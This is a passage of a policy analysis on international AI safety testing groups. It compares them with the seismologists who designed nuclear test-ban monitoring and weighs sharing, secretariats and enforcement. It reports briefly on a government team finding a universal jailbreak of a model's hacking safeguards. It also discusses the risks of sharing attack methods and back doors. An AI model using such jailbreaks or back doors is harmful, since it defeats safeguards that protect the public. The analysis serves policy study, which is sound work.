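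### Closed or public output

When a group makes its work public, people outside the group can use it. The editors of the International Seismic Code could adopt the seismologists' message format because it was public, and any evaluator can follow the Network's guide. Closed work can deal with flaws that have not been fixed yet, as the American and British institutes' tests did. OpenAI and Anthropic published descriptions of those flaws after dealing with them, so the choice between public and closed work was partly a choice about when to publish.

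ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute's paper on disclosure, distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as governments may get more sensitive material, and developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it. The paper names members of the Network among the institutions that might securely receive jailbreak methods, and suggests that they could also hold secret test questions. It does not set up a channel for either purpose.

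The Five Eyes' June 2026 warning shows the drawback of publishing a conclusion without its evidence. Secrecy can also hide results, so the AI Partnership for Defense's low score is weak evidence against closed groups.

### Joint work or talk

Joint tests exposed problems that a discussion would probably have missed. The seismologists learned that a quarter of their data never arrived, and the Network's pilot uncovered a marking error of six percentage points. In both cases, members found the fault because several institutions tried to do the same job and got different results.

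The scale exaggerates the advantage of joint work, because any group that makes a joint product reaches level 3. A group that only talks cannot score above 2 unless it changes a decision. IDAIS and the Singapore Consensus also reached level 3 by drafting texts together, without running an experiment.

A later project on the same nuclear test ban helps show how regular joint work differs from a looser exchange. In March 2008 the treaty organisation's provisional staff launched the International Scientific Studies project to assess the monitoring system and find useful new research. More than 600 people from 100 countries attended its conference in June 2009, where scientists presented over 200 studies. Most of the scientists had done their research for other reasons, though much of it turned out to be relevant. Specialists in data analysis and seismology needed several meetings just to work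 out how one field could help the other.

Dahlman concluded from this experience that a complex technical problem needs long-term work and someone to coordinate it, and that one-off meetings and publications are not enough. He was arguing for a new scientific network on nuclear disarmament at the time, so he had a reason to favour that conclusion. But he also reports that many of the earlier group's experts went on to help run the treaty's monitoring, so the joint work had trained people as well as produced a design. Kenya's limited role in the Network's tests suggests that such training depends on members running the work themselves.

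### Host-country or neutral secretariat

UN staff supported the seismologists, while national institutions ran the data centres. In the final trial, the only data centre was in Washington. The group therefore had a neutral place to meet and equipment that one government paid for. This arrangement may also suit AI testing, which needs expensive computers and specialists.

A host can influence what a group publishes. The Network's guide, NAAIMES (2026), builds mainly on a draft from the American centre that hosted the San Diego meeting, though nobody has shown that this made the technical advice worse.

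The United States did not support the UN panel despite its neutral secretariat, and China took part in the International AI Safety Report even though its secretariat was largely British. Continuity of leadership looks at least as important as the secretariat's location. International bodies usually rotate their chairmen, but the seismologists had only two in twenty years, which Dahlman credits with keeping the work focused. The Network's leadership passed from the United States to Britain in about a year, and the Network would struggle if Britain lost interest.

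### Which safety research rivals can share

Allies can exchange material that rivals would withhold. A team led from the University of Oxford examined where rivals might still work together, and Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks:

- The research could make dangerous AI capabilities more advanced everywhere.
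- It could help a rival more than it helps the country sharing it.
- It could expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in computer networks.
- A partner could use the project to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software.

They then apply these risks to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | A danger of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's security |
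| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may push standards that favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner may use it to build dangerous systems |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's hacking ability | The method may teach others to get more out of a model |

The first two areas look easiest. Verification usually means checking a claim that both sides already know. If a developer says it trained a model on a particular dataset, a verifier needs to confirm or refute that claim without having to discover everything else in the training data. Similarly, under the Open Skies Treaty, countries allowed observation flights over their territory but agreed beforehand on the sensors and how much detail they could record.

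Protocols put existing knowledge into agreed wording. Two governments can define an incident or set out the steps of a safety check without revealing a new training method. The main danger is political, because a country can use a standard to protect its industry or weaken the science.

Verification has technical dangers too. A rival might build a flaw into the checking system and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They don't estimate the benefits of cooperating in each area, and methods that are easy to share may still be far from ready. Two of the paper's authors have a professional interest in dialogue because they work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS.

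The seismologists' case fits this analysis well because rival blocs built a verification system together. The Network made progress in evaluation, one of the harder areas, but its members are mostly allies or close partners. They also relied mainly on public questions and models that anyone could download, which left fewer secrets to protect.

Different kinds of alignment research fall at different points on this scale. Guest and Williams warned that training methods that make a model safer can also make it more useful to a rival. Methods for checking whether a monitoring system notices misbehaviour carry less of this risk, and Bucknall and colleagues consider them more suitable for cooperation than direct tests of a model's abilities. Rivals might therefore begin by cooperating on ways to test monitoring systems or off-switches, while keeping their training methods to themselves.

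In model testing, statistical methods are easier to share than prompts. Advice on reporting uncertainty gives away almost nothing. But when testers told models to "think step by step" to bring out their abilities, performance improved so much that some developers built the instruction into their products. Thurnherr points out that a competitor can also learn from test results which dangerous research is worth pursuing. Rivals could compare results on false or biased content more safely than results on biological weapons.

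Attack methods are the worst candidates for sharing with a rival government, because an attacker can use a working jailbreak as soon as it arrives. The rival usually needs only a warning and, once it exists, the repair. An exception is a flaw in software that both countries use. Each country has a reason to want the flaw repaired everywhere but also a reason to exploit it first, so it would be safest to tell the software's maintainers before anyone else.

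The United States has sometimes shared protective technology without doing joint research. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and each country was safer if the other had them. An AI safety method that met both conditions would also be worth sharing.

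### Do groups without powers matter?

None of the groups in the table can order a company to hand over a model, fix it or delay its release. Critics can reasonably question the value of a group if companies can refuse to take part when the stakes are highest.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is probably their best example. In April 2026, UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak that defeated the model's safeguards against hacking requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public had only OpenAI's word for the fix, and that the company had no obligation to listen to the institute. UK AISI is the best-funded institute in the Network, and if it cannot check a model, sharing its findings with nine other members will not make up for the missing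 test.

Companies may withhold information that the law does not require them to provide, and an institute may not know what to ask for. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a regulator that could demand access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Britain's AI minister has defended voluntary testing but has not ruled out legislation (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*).

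Research on treaties gives the critics some support. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies and found that treaties succeeded consistently only in trade and finance. In other areas, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to improve results. Groups of officials and researchers usually have even less legal force than a treaty.

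Governments can use powers that their joint groups lack. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 because of concerns about hacking. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, approved of the intervention but complained that officials had no defined standard for deciding when a model was safe to release. A measurement group can help write such a standard without the power to give orders.

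Voluntary testing has also changed what companies do. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after government testers defeated them, although no law required it to. Research on treaties also partly supports regular meetings of officials and researchers. Hoffman and colleagues found that successful treaties worked mainly by changing norms and habits, not through long-term legal processes, and such meetings could bring about some of the same changes.

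In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that where strong institutions are missing, coordination should be compared with no coordination, not with a guarantee of safety. He thinks openness alone could help a good deal. Under his proposal, companies and governments would file plans for how they would respond to particular emergencies, so that others could find gaps beforehand. But he would also reward good plans with benefits such as access to public contracts. Participants would forfeit money if they ignored the triggers in their own plans, so even his proposal needs someone with power over them.

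*Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* reports that international public health rules can secure compliance even without strong legal force. It also notes that critics routinely question countries' assessments of their own preparedness, because governments can manipulate the results. A voluntary AI group would have a similar problem if it relied on companies to assess themselves.

A more ambitious answer is an international body with regulatory powers. Belfield (2024) proposes one in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It could grow out of the Network, starting with model tests and later inspecting data centres. Countries that did not follow its rules would lose access to the most advanced chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. He assumes that frontier AI will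 continue to need enormous, visible data centres, and accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced that need. The United States voted against even a UN panel with no regulatory power, so early agreement on inspectors is unlikely.

The critics are right that access and incident reporting need national laws, because a group's members cannot share information they never receive. Their argument is less convincing for testing methods, where groups without legal powers have already produced useful work. A government that gains the power to stop a release will still need a reliable way to decide when to use it.

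### What so few cases can show

Even if each of the five design choices had only two options, there would be 32 possible combinations, and the table has only eleven rows, so most combinations have no example. The rows are also not independent. Bengio had a leading role in four of them, and British government staff coordinate the Network, help run the International AI Safety Report and test company models.

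The seismologists have an especially strong influence on any comparison. They had twenty years, a parent conference, a technology that changed fairly slowly and, eventually, a treaty that needed their design. Any of these could explain their success better than their membership or secretariat does. The difference in age alone makes it unfair to compare them with the Network. Two years after its creation, the Group of Scientific Experts had written a design, but its first large trial was still six years away. At the same age, the Network had run three joint tests and published a guide, though the models it tests go out of date much faster than seismographs do.

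Changes within one group are better evidence than differences between groups, because more of the background stays the same. The Network's ten members agreed on broad principles in 2024 and then, after narrowing their task, wrote instructions that a tester could follow. The narrower task may be only part of the reason, because the members had also gained two years of experience and Britain had taken over the coordination. The cause is clearer for the seismologists, who stopped producing conflicting lists of events when they replaced four data centres with one, because that centre produced a single list.
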